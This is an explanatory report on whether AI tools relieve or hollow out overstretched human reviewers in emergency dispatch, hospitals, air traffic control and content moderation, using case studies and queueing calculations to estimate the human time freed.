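# Using AI to relieve overstretched human reviewers in safety-critical work

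## What overstretched reviewers do and what AI is asked to take over

In safety-critical work, a missed case or a late decision can injure or kill someone. Much of this work consists of judging which incoming cases need action. A nurse decides which patient to see first, a dispatcher decides which caller needs an ambulance, an air traffic controller judges which two aircraft are getting too close, and a content moderator decides which video to take down. All of them are reviewers, people who apply trained judgement to incoming cases to prevent harm. A person who checks an AI system's output before anyone relies on it is also a reviewer.

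Many employers are short of reviewers and are bringing in AI to help. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42 per cent of 911 centres, which answer emergency calls in North America, were using, piloting or evaluating AI. It is meant to bring relief, meaning that the work takes less human time in total and outcomes are at least as good as before. It may instead lead to hollowing out, in which staff, skill or attention are lost after automation and people can no longer do the part of the work left to them.

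### One person with too many cases

Kenneth Morris, aged 78, was readmitted to Hull Royal Infirmary in England on 8 December 2025 with delirium and malnutrition. Staff judged him at high risk of falling, and the next day he fell while nobody was watching. A nurse should then have stayed with him one to one, but none did. He fell again on 10 December, bled inside his skull and died within hours. In *Kenneth Morris*, the coroner, Marks (2026), blamed "a combination of understaffing and more pressing cases on the ward", after hearing evidence that one-to-one care would have prevented the second fall. Overstretched nurses attend to the most urgent patients first, which can leave someone in real but not yet urgent danger alone.

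When an emergency call centre is overstretched, callers wait in a queue. *America's 911 System Is Facing Its Own Emergency* (Duncan, 2026) recounts how Caitlin Ditta of Oakland, California, began to haemorrhage on 4 July 2023, a few weeks after giving birth. She and her husband dialled 911 repeatedly on two phones, and nobody picked up. In 2023 Oakland's call takers answered 42 per cent of 911 calls within 15 seconds, against a state target of 90 per cent, and 30 per cent of callers waited more than a minute, according to the city auditors' report, *Inadequate 9-1-1 Staffing and Outdated Beat Boundaries* (Lin, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The report also describes how delays cause further delays. People who are still waiting for an officer ring again to ask what has happened, and agitated callers take longer to talk to, which keeps the call taker from the next person. Other callers hang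 up before anyone answers, and between 2020 and 2024 the rate of abandoned calls closely tracked answering time, with a correlation of 0.92. Some of the people who hung up had misdialled, but others probably meant to call.

The midair collision near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on the night of 29 January 2025 shows what overload does to attention. One controller was working two positions at once, one for aeroplanes and one for helicopters. Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that he handled between 7 and 12 aircraft at a time in the last 20 minutes. In the last two minutes, he and the pilots exchanged 29 radio transmissions. About 20 seconds before the collision, with an automatic conflict alert sounding, he asked an army helicopter crew whether they had a nearby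 passenger jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. The rules required him to issue a safety alert giving the other aircraft's position and an action to take. By Homendy's account, asking the question took less mental effort than issuing the alert, and the controller had little to spare. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The NTSB listed the high workload of the combined positions among the causes, along with a failure to evaluate the helicopter routes and too much reliance on pilots to keep clear of one another by eye.

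Harm from a moderation queue is harder to trace to a single decision. Moderators judge whether posts break a platform's rules, and those judgements also train the automatic filters. In RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a former Facebook moderator described the job as "continuous, high-volume exposure to human distress". StartupTalky's *TikTok Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Cutting Jobs Worldwide* reports a trade union's claim that each TikTok moderator reviews up to 1,000 videos a day. That figure is a maximum and comes from one side of a labour dispute, but over an eight-hour shift without breaks it would leave less than 29 seconds for each video. A moderator can spot a beheading in that time, but irony in a second language is harder to recognise.

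People who check AI face a less dramatic version of the same problem. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they read logs of an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. The group was tiny and the stakes were low, but Faas and colleagues link such conditions to a wider danger that checkers who cannot understand a system, affect it or keep their attention on it will drift into nominal review, where they sign off on work without really examining it.

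### Three kinds of shortage

Sometimes employers cannot fill posts. Another Hull coroner, Robinson (2026), in *Patricia Walker*, found that a frailty ward had been running below its required staffing, and was still below it at the time of the inquest, because "recruitment is difficult". In air traffic control, the obstacle is partly training. New controllers learn on the job for anything from 18 months to more than four years, and the shortage slows this training because, as Robyn (2025) points out in *Air traffic controllers and why there aren't enough of them*, their teachers are senior controllers whose time is already short.

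Other posts disappear because an employer cuts them or declines to fund them. The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025) describes the company's plan to replace its entire 150-person Berlin moderation team with AI and contractors. Hospitals make such choices too. Kaitiaki's *Five years after Len's death and emergency department is 15-FTE understaffed* (2025) reports that a New Zealand coroner used the words "consciously deciding" about the understaffing of an emergency department. A 78-year-old man there fell from his bedside and died while a nurse was fetching a wheelchair.

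Demand can also outgrow staffing when no jobs have been cut. Calls to Oakland's 911 line rose by an average of 10 per cent a year from 2020 to 2024, while authorised posts in the call centre rose from 83 to 90. The London emergency department described in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Debapriya Ghosh and David Ward Prevention of future deaths report* (2025) had too few cubicles and nurses for the number of patients and how ill they were. Two frail elderly men waited there for many hours with only their families to look after them. Both fell after their families went home for the night, and both died of their injuries.

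Real cases mix these causes. Oakland had vacancies as well as rising demand, and its rosters made the shortage worse by putting the fewest call takers on duty between five and eight in the morning, just as calls were climbing. The Washington tower was below its target staffing level, yet Homendy reports that enough controllers were on duty that night to work the two positions separately. The supervisor had left them combined. Bad rosters and bad decisions about who works which position can both be fixed without AI, so a buyer should rule them out before paying for a system.

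The fair comparison for an AI tool depends on the kind of shortage. If a post has been vacant for years, the tool should be compared with having no reviewer, and even a mediocre tool may be better than that. If the employer has cut the post, the tool should be compared with the person who used to do the job. If demand is growing, the comparison has to hold the number of cases constant. When calls rise 10 per cent a year, for example, a tool that removes a tenth of the work offsets only about one year of growth.

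Claims of relief often fail to separate these baselines. Route Fifty's *AI helps dispatch centers do more with less, El Paso official says* (2025) gives both staffing shortages and budget cuts as the reasons US public safety agencies are turning to AI. Relief means that the work needs fewer hours, but a budget cut only reduces the hours available to do it. If managers remove posts first and then count the saving as proof that the AI works, they have shown only that they are paying fewer people. Anyone judging such a claim should ask how many posts the employer would be trying to fill without the AI.

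### Five forms of help

In diversion, AI handles routine cases from start to finish and passes the rest to human reviewers, which is called escalation. Staff at US dispatch centres answer both emergency and non-emergency calls, and the centres mostly use diversion for the non-emergency ones. The NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, reports that AI tools cut non-emergency calls by up to 40 per cent at Jeffcom 911 and by 36 per cent on average in Monterey County. Simpler technology can sometimes be enough. After Oakland introduced an automated phone tree for non-emergency calls in February 2024, the number of calls fell, as did the share of callers who gave up.

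With alerting, AI monitors a stream of cases and calls a person's attention to some of them. The conflict alert in the Washington tower is conventional software, but it works the same way, and AI alerts share its limits. A person still has to notice the alert, understand it and act, and it tends to arrive when that person is busiest. The controller remembered spotting the conflict during his own scan of the traffic, and his supervisor did not remember the alert going off.

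AI can also take over paperwork or monitoring from the reviewer, such as transcribing a call, drafting a nurse's notes or using a camera to watch a patient who is likely to climb out of bed. In the Washington tower, an assistant controller was responsible for looking out for conflicts, but when the alert sounded she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The investigators concluded that the writing should have waited. The emergency communications staff in Carey's survey wanted AI to start with transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. Translation could help a lot in a city like Oakland, where calls through an interpreter lasted five minutes longer than average in 2024.

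AI can replace one of two human readers only where a second opinion is already routine. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently and settle their disagreements afterwards. If AI replaces one of them, a human still looks at every image, but there is no longer a second human who might catch the first one's mistakes.

In the last form, AI makes the decisions and people handle the exceptions. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI was already doing half of the content review at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and that the company aimed to raise that share to about 90 per cent. This form leaves people with different work from diversion. A dispatch centre that diverts calls about parked cars still sends emergencies to human call takers. On a platform where AI decides,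 serious cases also go through the AI, and people see those that it escalates or that users appeal.

### Two rival expectations

Ty Wooten, of a body that helps set standards for emergency dispatch, argues that taking routine calls out of the queue would let call takers concentrate "on the ones that really matter", according to a summary published by NCJA, a US criminal justice association. The same summary quotes Brandon Abley of the National Emergency Number Association, who is hopeful but worries that if AI takes the easy calls, a dispatcher's shift may become one emergency after another. That could put more strain on dispatchers' mental health even at a centre where they concentrate better on urgent calls, as Wooten expects.

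Showing that AI has relieved reviewers requires evidence both that the work takes less human time in total and that outcomes have held steady or improved. The total includes time spent handling escalated cases, checking the AI and later correcting errors that got through. If hours fall but outcomes worsen, the service has only become cheaper. Hours may also stay the same while the work grows more intense. Faas and colleagues cite earlier research which found that automation often condensed people's workload when designers had expected to reduce it.

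The signs of hollowing out are different and concern the reviewers who remain. They take longer to reach escalated cases or decide them less well than before. They perform worse when the system is switched off, or stop catching its mistakes when it is on. These changes can build up slowly while the daily figures look fine, so a deployment can relieve reviewers in its first year and hollow out their work by its third. Job cuts alone do not show hollowing out, because a smaller team may still be able to do the work that is left.

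*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" remain, that the AI misreads nuance, especially outside English, and that users struggle to get wrongly removed posts restored. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian as saying that some teams lost half or even two-thirds of their people. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 per cent more violations. These accounts can both be true, because the average can improve while the remaining errors are concentrated in particular languages and subtle cases, where fewer people are now left to fix them. Meta's figures would be more convincing if the company broke them down by language and published how long appeals take.

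Predictions of harm need the same scrutiny. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the advocacy group APC, warns of danger to users in the global South and cites the rise in hate speech on X after Elon Musk cut much of its safety staff. But Musk also reinstated suspended accounts and changed the platform's approach to moderation, so the rise cannot be attributed to the staff cuts alone. When TikTok announced hundreds of moderator layoffs in Britain, OECD's *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation* (2025) classified the announcement as a hazard rather than an incident, because harm was plausible but nobody had yet reported any.

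### The ladder of evidence

Results from these deployments fall into three levels, and a result at one level does not establish a result at the next. The lowest level is output measures, which count what the system did, such as calls diverted, alerts raised or posts removed. The middle level is human time freed. The highest level is outcome measures, which count what happened to people, such as deaths, injuries or cancers found in time.

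The 40 per cent cut in non-emergency calls at Jeffcom is an output measure. In Oakland, the non-emergency line carried roughly half as many calls as the emergency lines in 2023, so the same cut there would have removed only about 13 per cent of all calls. Call takers in Oakland also put non-emergency callers on hold whenever an emergency comes in. Part of the benefit would therefore be shorter waits for people reporting problems like abandoned cars, and emergency callers, such as someone with a haemorrhage, might notice little difference.

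Saving time improves outcomes only if somebody spends that time on the cases that were going wrong. An hour saved on notes would have helped Kenneth Morris if a nurse had spent it at his bedside, and the Washington tower had spare controllers whom nobody assigned. Faster service does not by itself show that outcomes have improved. Lin and colleagues found that less urgent police calls that ended in cancellation had a median response time 2.2 hours longer than calls that ended in an arrest, but they caution that the nature of a call affects both how fast officers come and how it ends. Separating the effect of response time from the effect of the type of call requires a causal analysis.

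Inferring better outcomes directly from correct alerts is even riskier. The conflict alert in Washington sounded before the collision, as its designers intended, so a tally of correct alerts would count it as a success even though the aircraft collided. A system may also improve outcomes without saving anyone time, because it finds sick patients whom nurses would have missed and so gives the nurses more to do. That can be an excellent reason to buy it, but a hospital that cuts nursing posts because of such a result will leave fewer nurses to do the extra work.

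## Working out whether the AI will free any human time

Before signing a contract for an AI system, an employer can estimate how much human time it will free. The employer first records how many cases of each type currently arrive in an hour, how many minutes each type takes, and which group of staff has the least time to spare. The employer then estimates how many minutes staff would spend on each type of case that would go through the AI, including review and rework (later correcting errors that got through).

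### Fewer calls, longer calls

Suppose 100 calls reach a dispatch centre in an hour. Seventy are easy and take 2 minutes each, and 30 are hard and take 8 minutes each, so the call takers have 380 minutes of work. An AI system then takes over 50 of the easy calls from start to finish, which removes 100 minutes and leaves 280. The call takers now handle half as many calls but have only 26 per cent less work. Their average call takes 5.6 minutes instead of 3.8, because most of the calls that still reach them are hard.

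Eight call takers have 480 minutes available in that hour, so their utilisation (time demanded divided by time available) is 79 per cent without the AI. With the AI, six call takers would have 360 minutes for 280 minutes of work. Their utilisation would be 78 per cent, almost the same as before, so the AI frees two posts. If a manager halved the staff because calls had halved, the remaining four would have only 240 minutes for the same work. Their utilisation would be 117 per cent, and the backlog would grow by about seven calls every hour until callers started giving up. Even six call takers would fall behind during an outage, when all 380 minutes of work would come back to them.

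The example also favours the AI by assuming that it never hands a call to a person. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in which 302 customer service workers supervised an AI agent that answered standard enquiries, while 345 others worked without it. A person eventually took over in 65 per cent of the chats that the agent handled. Those chats lasted longer than comparable chats that a person had handled throughout, by about 10 per cent when the worker stepped in unprompted, 19 per cent when software flagged a technical problem, and 41 per cent when it flagged an annoyed customer. The chats that the agent finished alone were so much shorter that the average duration of chats eligible for AI still fell by 17 per cent. But under 6 per cent of all chats were eligible,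 and average duration across the whole service fell by only 3 per cent.

Some of the escalated chats would probably have run long anyway. The researchers matched chats on topic, customer and worker, but they could not account for everything that makes a problem difficult. The agent is also more than two years old, and a current one might hand over far fewer chats. A planner should still ask the vendor what share of cases the AI hands back to people, and time those cases separately. If 20 of the 50 diverted calls in the dispatch example came back, and each took 3 minutes because the call taker had to go over the story again, people would have 340 minutes of work and the saving would fall from 26 per cent to about 11 per cent.

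### Timing the work and finding the bottleneck

Logs usually record how long a case was open, which can be very different from how long someone worked on it. The average chat in the Alibaba data lasted 462 seconds, but the worker was active in it for only 248 seconds, because workers typically had about three chats open at once. Multiplying open time by the number of chats would therefore make the workload look nearly twice as large as it was. Escalated chats lasted longer, but they did not necessarily take more human time, because their recorded length includes the time the AI agent spent handling the opening messages.

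When nobody has logged working time, a planner can sometimes estimate it from other records. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) estimated reading times from a hospital system that recorded only when a radiologist closed each case. They measured the gap between one closure and the next, excluding gaps of more than an hour and days with fewer than 30 cases. They did this only for trainees, because senior radiologists do other work between cases. Chest scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs took between 11 and 12 minutes on average, and other exams took about 6. A single department-wide average would have badly underestimated the time needed for the chest scans.

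Asking staff how much time AI saves them is a poor substitute for measuring it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, on 16 experienced programmers doing 246 tasks, some with the AI tools of early 2025 and some without. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, and their own estimates of the effect were out by about 40 percentage points. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people probably haven't become better at judging their own speed. The 19 per cent figure gives short and long tasks equal weight. Staffing plans depend on total hours, and by that measure the slowdown was 24 per cent.

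The planner then works out utilisation for each group of staff separately, hour by hour. At a centre where call takers are 79 per cent busy and the dispatchers who send the ambulances are 95 per cent busy, diverting calls about parked cars frees no dispatcher time, because those calls never reached the dispatchers. AI can also create a new bottleneck. If it drafts what junior staff used to write, the load moves to the senior people who approve the drafts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes this happening at a company where the queue for substantive human review slowed as the volume of code grew.

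Moving urgent cases up a queue helps only when other cases are waiting, so the benefit can depend on the time of day. Thompson and colleagues studied a hospital that had bought an AI tool to move scans with suspected lung clots to the front of the reading queue. This is a form of alerting, and it does not shorten anyone's reading. In working hours, radiologists reported on patients with clots 22 minutes sooner on average than before the tool arrived. On nights and weekends, the difference was under 3 minutes and could easily have been chance. With three radiologists on duty, the study's figures imply a utilisation of about 94 per cent in working hours and 64 per cent outside them.

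A queueing model built by the same team predicted savings of 30 minutes and 2 minutes, close to what happened. The match is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had recorded how many radiologists were on duty. The researchers ran the model with two to five, and the predictions that fit assume three. The period after the tool arrived also overlapped with the pandemic. Still, a buyer can use the model's forecast that the AI would have saved almost no time if a fourth radiologist had been on duty in working hours. A hospital that can hire another radiologist should compare that option with buying the AI.

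### Adding review and rework

If a person must check everything the AI produces, checking time limits the saving however good the AI becomes. Lijo calculates this limit for GDPval, a set of professional tasks on which OpenAI tests its models. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review someone else's attempt. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft had been perfect, drafting and reviewing would have been at most 3.6 times faster than having the expert do the task. OpenAI had announced that frontier models were roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure excludes reviewing. A newer model does not raise the limit much unless its output is also quicker to check.

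Reviewers also miss errors, which someone then has to correct. Lijo proposes dividing the minutes saved per case by the extra errors per case that get through, compared with working by hand. This gives a break-even correction time, and the AI saves time overall if correcting an error takes less than that. Suppose a case takes 6 minutes by hand, or 2 minutes to review once an AI has drafted it, and five more errors get through in every 100 cases. The AI saves 4 minutes per case and lets through 0.05 more errors, so the break-even time is 80 minutes per error. If each correction takes an hour, the net saving is 1 minute per case. This calculation covers only labour. If one of the extra errors injures a patient, the AI fails the test for relief even if it saves time.

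The error rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because the errors that matter are rare. Two failures in 100 audited cases are consistent with a true rate between about 0.2 and 7 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 2 per cent, an employer needs to audit about 150 cases and find no failures.

An overall rate can also hide very poor results on a rare type of case. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested methods that give a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent of the time. On some datasets, the standard method met its overall target even though its sets contained the right answer in fewer than 1 per cent of the rare, high-stakes cases. A dispatch centre should therefore audit cardiac arrests separately from noise complaints, even if collecting enough cases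 takes months.

### Why waits can grow when the average case gets quicker

Even a real saving in human time can leave people waiting longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show how, using a standard model of a queue. They write the human time that an AI-assisted case takes as

$$T = r + MR$$

where *r* is the time a person spends reviewing the AI's output, *M* is 1 if an error gets past the review and comes back and 0 if not, and *R* is the time needed to correct it. For cases that arrive at random and go to a single reviewer in order of arrival, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a case is

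$$W = \frac{\lambda \, E[T^2]}{2(1-\rho)}$$

Here λ (lambda) is the average number of cases arriving per minute, and ρ (rho) is utilisation, which equals λ times the average of *T*. *E*[*T*²] is the result of squaring the minutes each case takes, then averaging the squares.

The formula squares the time each case takes because a long case adds to waiting in two ways. More new cases arrive during an hour-long case than during a two-minute one, and each of them waits longer for the reviewer to be free. A single 62-minute case adds as much to the sum of squares as 961 two-minute cases. The bottom of the fraction accounts for congestion. As utilisation approaches 100 per cent, 1 − ρ approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

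Suppose a reviewer receives 9 cases an hour. Handling a case by hand takes 6 minutes on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. Utilisation is therefore 90 per cent. The average of the squared handling times is 72 square minutes, and the formula gives an average wait of 54 minutes.

With AI, the reviewer checks each draft in 2 minutes, but 5 per cent of cases come back and need another 60 minutes. The average time per case falls to 5 minutes and utilisation to 75 per cent, which frees 9 minutes of the reviewer's time each hour. But the average squared time rises to 196, and the wait in the queue increases to 58.8 minutes.

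| Route | Share of cases needing rework | Average human time per case | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | 6 min | 90% | 54 min |
| With AI | 2% | 3.2 min | 48% | 11.7 min |
| With AI | 5% | 5 min | 75% | 58.8 min |
| With AI | 6.7% | 6 min | 90% | 195 min |

Once about 4.8 per cent of cases need rework, waits are longer on the AI route than on the manual route. Above 6.7 per cent, the AI route also takes more human time, so it has no advantage left. These thresholds are so close that an audit of 100 cases could not show whether a system's rework rate is below both or above both. The rework rate can also rise when the queue is long, because reviewers then have reason to check less.

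The result depends on how busy the service already is. If 6 cases an hour arrive and 5 per cent need rework, people wait 9 minutes without AI and almost 20 with it. At 9.5 cases an hour, they wait 114 minutes without AI and about 74 with it. The time saved does little to shorten waits in a quiet service, where the occasional long correction makes them longer overall, but it outweighs the added irregularity when a service is near its limit. A trial on a quiet ward may therefore make a system look worse than it would be on a busy one.

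### When AI can rescue an overloaded queue

At 11 cases an hour, working by hand takes 66 minutes of every 60, and the backlog never clears. Bartolucci and Vivo give two conditions under which AI can stabilise such a queue. Reviewing an AI-assisted case, plus the expected rework, must take less human time than doing the case by hand. And the share of cases that goes through the AI, *x*, must be large enough:

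$$x > \frac{\lambda \tau_H - C}{\lambda(\tau_H - \tau_A)}$$

Here, τ_H is the average human time for a case done by hand, τ_A is the average human time for an AI-assisted case, including rework, and *C* is the reviewer time available per minute (1 for a single reviewer). The numerator is the overload, and the denominator is the time the team would save if every case went through the AI.

With 5 per cent rework, the overload is 6 minutes an hour and the AI can save at most 11 minutes, so more than 55 per cent of cases must go through it. With 2 per cent rework, 20 per cent of cases would be enough. Once arrivals reach 12 an hour, even sending every case through the AI is not enough at 5 per cent rework, because the work still fills the whole hour.

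A vendor's claim that its system drafts a report in seconds therefore does not show whether either condition is met. Meeting both guarantees only that the queue stops growing. If all 11 cases an hour go through the AI at 5 per cent rework, the average wait is still over three and a half hours. That is better than a backlog that never clears, but far too long for emergency calls.

In this model, splitting cases between the AI and manual routes never gives shorter waits than sending every case down the better route, provided each route could keep up with all the cases on its own. This is because the model treats all cases as alike. A real service can send the AI the types of case it handles well, which is another reason to count and time each type separately.

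### More reviewers, urgent cases and other people's rework

The model has only one reviewer, which makes the AI look worse than it would in a larger team. When one of several reviewers is stuck on an hour's correction, the others keep taking cases. *M/M/c Queues and the Poisson Clumping Heuristic* (2019) sets out the Erlang C formula, which gives the chance that all reviewers are busy when case times are exponential. The average wait follows from that chance. When three reviewers share 27 cases an hour by hand, the average wait is about 16 minutes, compared with 54 minutes for one reviewer with 9 cases an hour. No exact formula covers the irregular case times on the AI route, but a standard approximation gives a wait of about 15 minutes for the same team with 5 per cent rework. For ten reviewers and 90 cases an hour, the waits are about 4 minutes by hand and 2.4 with AI. Longer waits from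 using AI are therefore mainly a danger for small teams, such as a rural centre with one dispatcher at night.

The reviewer in the model also handles cases in order of arrival, whereas emergency services put urgent cases first. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) uses formulas for queues with that priority. If one case in ten is urgent and the single reviewer finishes the current case before starting another, an urgent case waits about 6 minutes on the manual route and 16 with AI, at 9 cases an hour and 5 per cent rework. The overall averages were nearly equal, but urgent cases wait much longer with AI because the reviewer may be in the middle of a long correction. If the reviewer can put the correction down at once, urgent cases wait under two minutes on either route. A rule allowing staff to interrupt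 rework costs almost nothing and may matter more than the choice of system.

Giving some patients priority delays others. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a radiologist reading brain scans with an AI tool that flagged blocked arteries. Using the tool delayed patients with a type of bleeding around the brain that it did not look for. Their average delay was less than about 15 minutes at the tool's most helpful setting, but grew to about 50 minutes as the tool raised more false alarms. The 16 minutes for urgent cases in the example above therefore applies only to cases that a person or system has recognised as urgent.

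Bartolucci and Vivo assume that rework falls on the team that let the error through, but it often falls on someone else, such as a clinic, an appeals desk or the next shift. With 5 per cent rework, the original reviewer's log would then show 18 minutes of work an hour, down from 54, and a wait of less than half a minute, while another team would spend 27 minutes an hour on corrections. The true saving is 9 minutes an hour, a quarter of the 36 shown in the log. The employer should decide how to trace errors back to the original cases before the system goes live, because afterwards the first team will have little reason to look.

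Real cases also arrive in bursts, as when a motorway pile-up produces dozens of calls in a few minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo expect the AI to lengthen waits more when this happens, but their approximation for irregular arrivals gives the opposite result in this example. If the gaps between cases vary twice as much as under random arrivals, the manual wait rises to 135 minutes and the AI wait to about 81. The manual wait suffers more because the reviewer has less spare time without the AI.

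These calculations assume a fixed number of arrivals, but AI may change that number too. When appeals, complaints and applications become easier to write, people send more of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. The risk is greatest where anyone can submit, as on a content platform, and much smaller on a hospital ward, where easier paperwork does not increase the number of people who fall ill.

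Even without such a surge, if calls of every type grew by 10 per cent a year, Oakland's overall rate, the growth would use up the 26 per cent saving from the first example in a little over three years.

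## Emergency dispatch: diverting routine calls and adding alerts

Dispatch centres look like a good place for AI to free human time, because many cannot fill their posts and much of what their staff answer is not an emergency. The trade site EMS1 reports that 74 per cent of centres had open positions in a 2025 survey by the National Emergency Number Association and Carbyne, which sells software to 911 centres, down from 82 per cent. That figure doesn't show how many positions each centre had open. Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin* cites a 2023 industry survey in which more than a third of US centres had vacancy rates above 30 per cent.

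The share of non-emergency calls varies widely. Sheriff's dispatchers in San Diego County, California, received more than 300,000 emergency calls and nearly 400,000 calls on the non-emergency line in 2025, according to *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026). In Arlington County, Virginia, non-emergency calls made up 77 per cent of the total in 2022, while in Oakland they made up only about a third. Where the same people answer both lines, AI can take more work off them when the share of non-emergency calls is high.

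Carey's figure of 42 per cent includes centres that are only piloting or evaluating AI, so the share using it daily must be lower. The 740 professionals who answered that survey broadly agreed that AI would never replace human public safety workers. Alerts during emergency calls are less common than diversion of routine calls, but researchers have studied them more rigorously.

### How Arlington County diverts a call

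Arlington has about 240,000 residents and a dispatch centre with 53 staff, including administrators. The centre's operations manager describes its system in Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* (PSAPs are 911 centres). In 2022, staff logged 19,318 notices of towed or repossessed vehicles and 24,097 calls about fire alarms, partly because Virginia requires owners to report alarms that are out of service. That year they also handled 839 cardiac arrests and 320 building fires.

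In spring 2023 the centre connected its non-emergency line to Amazon's cloud AI services. For about a month, the system asked callers why they were ringing and recorded the answers. Staff then grouped phrases that meant the same thing and built a workflow, a short script leading to a web page, for each common reason for calling.

They first used a workflow when a derecho, a long line of violent windstorms, hit the county and residents called about fallen trees, power cuts and dead traffic lights. Callers hear a greeting that tells them to hang up and dial 911 in an emergency, and then say why they are calling. The system compares their words with the phrases listed for each workflow. If it finds a match, it asks the caller to confirm that the call is about the storm. If the caller says no, the system transfers them to a call taker. Otherwise, it offers to text them a link to the county's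 online reporting page and then ends the call. Callers can opt out at several points and join the queue for a person.

The AI only identifies what the caller wants and directs them to a web page where they can file a report or find information. Arlington already had a page for reporting storm damage, but it had to open its towing records to the public before it could divert people looking for their cars. A centre without such pages would have nowhere to send callers, however accurately the software identified their requests. More recent systems hold a conversation and take the report themselves. Arlington was preparing to launch a bot that uses public web pages to answer questions in the caller's own language.

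Administrative (non-emergency) calls fell by 22,167 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. If the 2022 calls came evenly through the year, that is about a sixth of administrative calls and 13 per cent of all calls. AI does not account for the whole drop, because the county also hired a vendor to handle tow notices, which had been arriving at about 9,700 every six months. If all of those went to the vendor, they would explain up to 44 per cent of the fall. Kane gives no emergency answer times or patient outcomes, so the paper does not show whether people in cardiac arrest got help any sooner.

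Kane also counts 74,601 "workflow interactions" between May 2024 and February 2025, and uses them to project about 104,000 diverted calls a year. That is more than twice the annual rate implied by the drop in calls. The county had added workflows by then, which may explain part of the gap. But a caller can enter a workflow, opt out and still need a call taker, so the count may overstate how many calls the call takers were spared.

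Fire alarm and towing calls probably took up little staff time. Kane estimates that they took three hours of each shift. There were about 119 of these calls a day, so if the centre ran two shifts a day, three hours works out at about three minutes a call. This suggests he means three hours for the whole room, not per call taker. With eight people on a 12-hour shift, that would be about 3 per cent of their paid time, although these calls were 13 per cent of all calls. As in the earlier example of easy and hard calls, counting calls instead of time overstates the saving.

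### Why diversion rates are hard to compare

Lake County, Indiana, brought in an AI call taker during a "critical staffing shortage", according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). The system handled more than 35,000 calls within months. Whether that is a lot depends on the centre's total call volume and how many of the 35,000 calls a person had to finish.

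The Willamette Valley Communications Center in Oregon takes around 500,000 calls a year for 32 public safety agencies, and non-emergency callers had been waiting on hold for up to 25 minutes. The assistant fire chief who runs the center told Norcross (2026), for *Have a non-emergency?*, that AI was handling 60.7 per cent of calls one month into a trial on six lines, compared with his target of 40 per cent.

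Other centres report rates from 30 per cent to almost 100 per cent. In April 2024 the system in Monterey County, California, resolved 2,920 of 9,635 calls without a call taker, according to NTIA's *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*. Officials in Volusia County, Florida, say their system successfully resolves 98.5 per cent of non-emergency reports, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*. The gap probably overstates the difference in performance. The Florida rate seems to leave out calls that the AI passes to a dispatcher as emergencies, and "resolved" may only mean that the AI took down a report for somebody else to act on.

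The earlier figures for reductions at Jeffcom and in Monterey County come from NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025). In it, the agency draws on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders, and urges centres to adopt AI. A buyer would learn more from a measure that every centre could calculate in the same way, such as the share of all calls to the line that ended without reaching a person and did not lead to another call within a day.

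San Diego's figures are more informative because they show where the calls went. The sheriff's office launched its system in March 2026, and in the first week it diverted almost 20 per cent of non-emergency calls away from 911 dispatchers. The system is meant to send callers to the right person, so most of these calls did not end with the AI. Many callers needed the city police or another agency. For those calls, the dispatcher saves the minute or so that redirecting them would have taken, but the other agency does the same work as before.

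Non-emergency callers who still needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds on one Tuesday after the launch, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. One day is weak evidence, since two sick dispatchers or a bad crash could account for the difference. But the system is cheap. It cost about $50,000 to set up and costs $150,000 a year to run, which is roughly $2 per diverted call if the 20 per cent rate lasts.

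The office expects the diverted share to rise to nearly half once it has hired ten people to answer non-emergency calls from home. Those ten would therefore divert more calls than the AI did in its first week. They will be paid less and need less training than certified 911 dispatchers, and they will fill 10 of the 17 vacancies among the office's 115 dispatcher posts. This may be a sensible use of vacant posts, but it will leave the office with ten fewer posts for people who can answer 911 calls, which would matter in a wildfire or an earthquake.

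### Emergency lines and hidden emergencies

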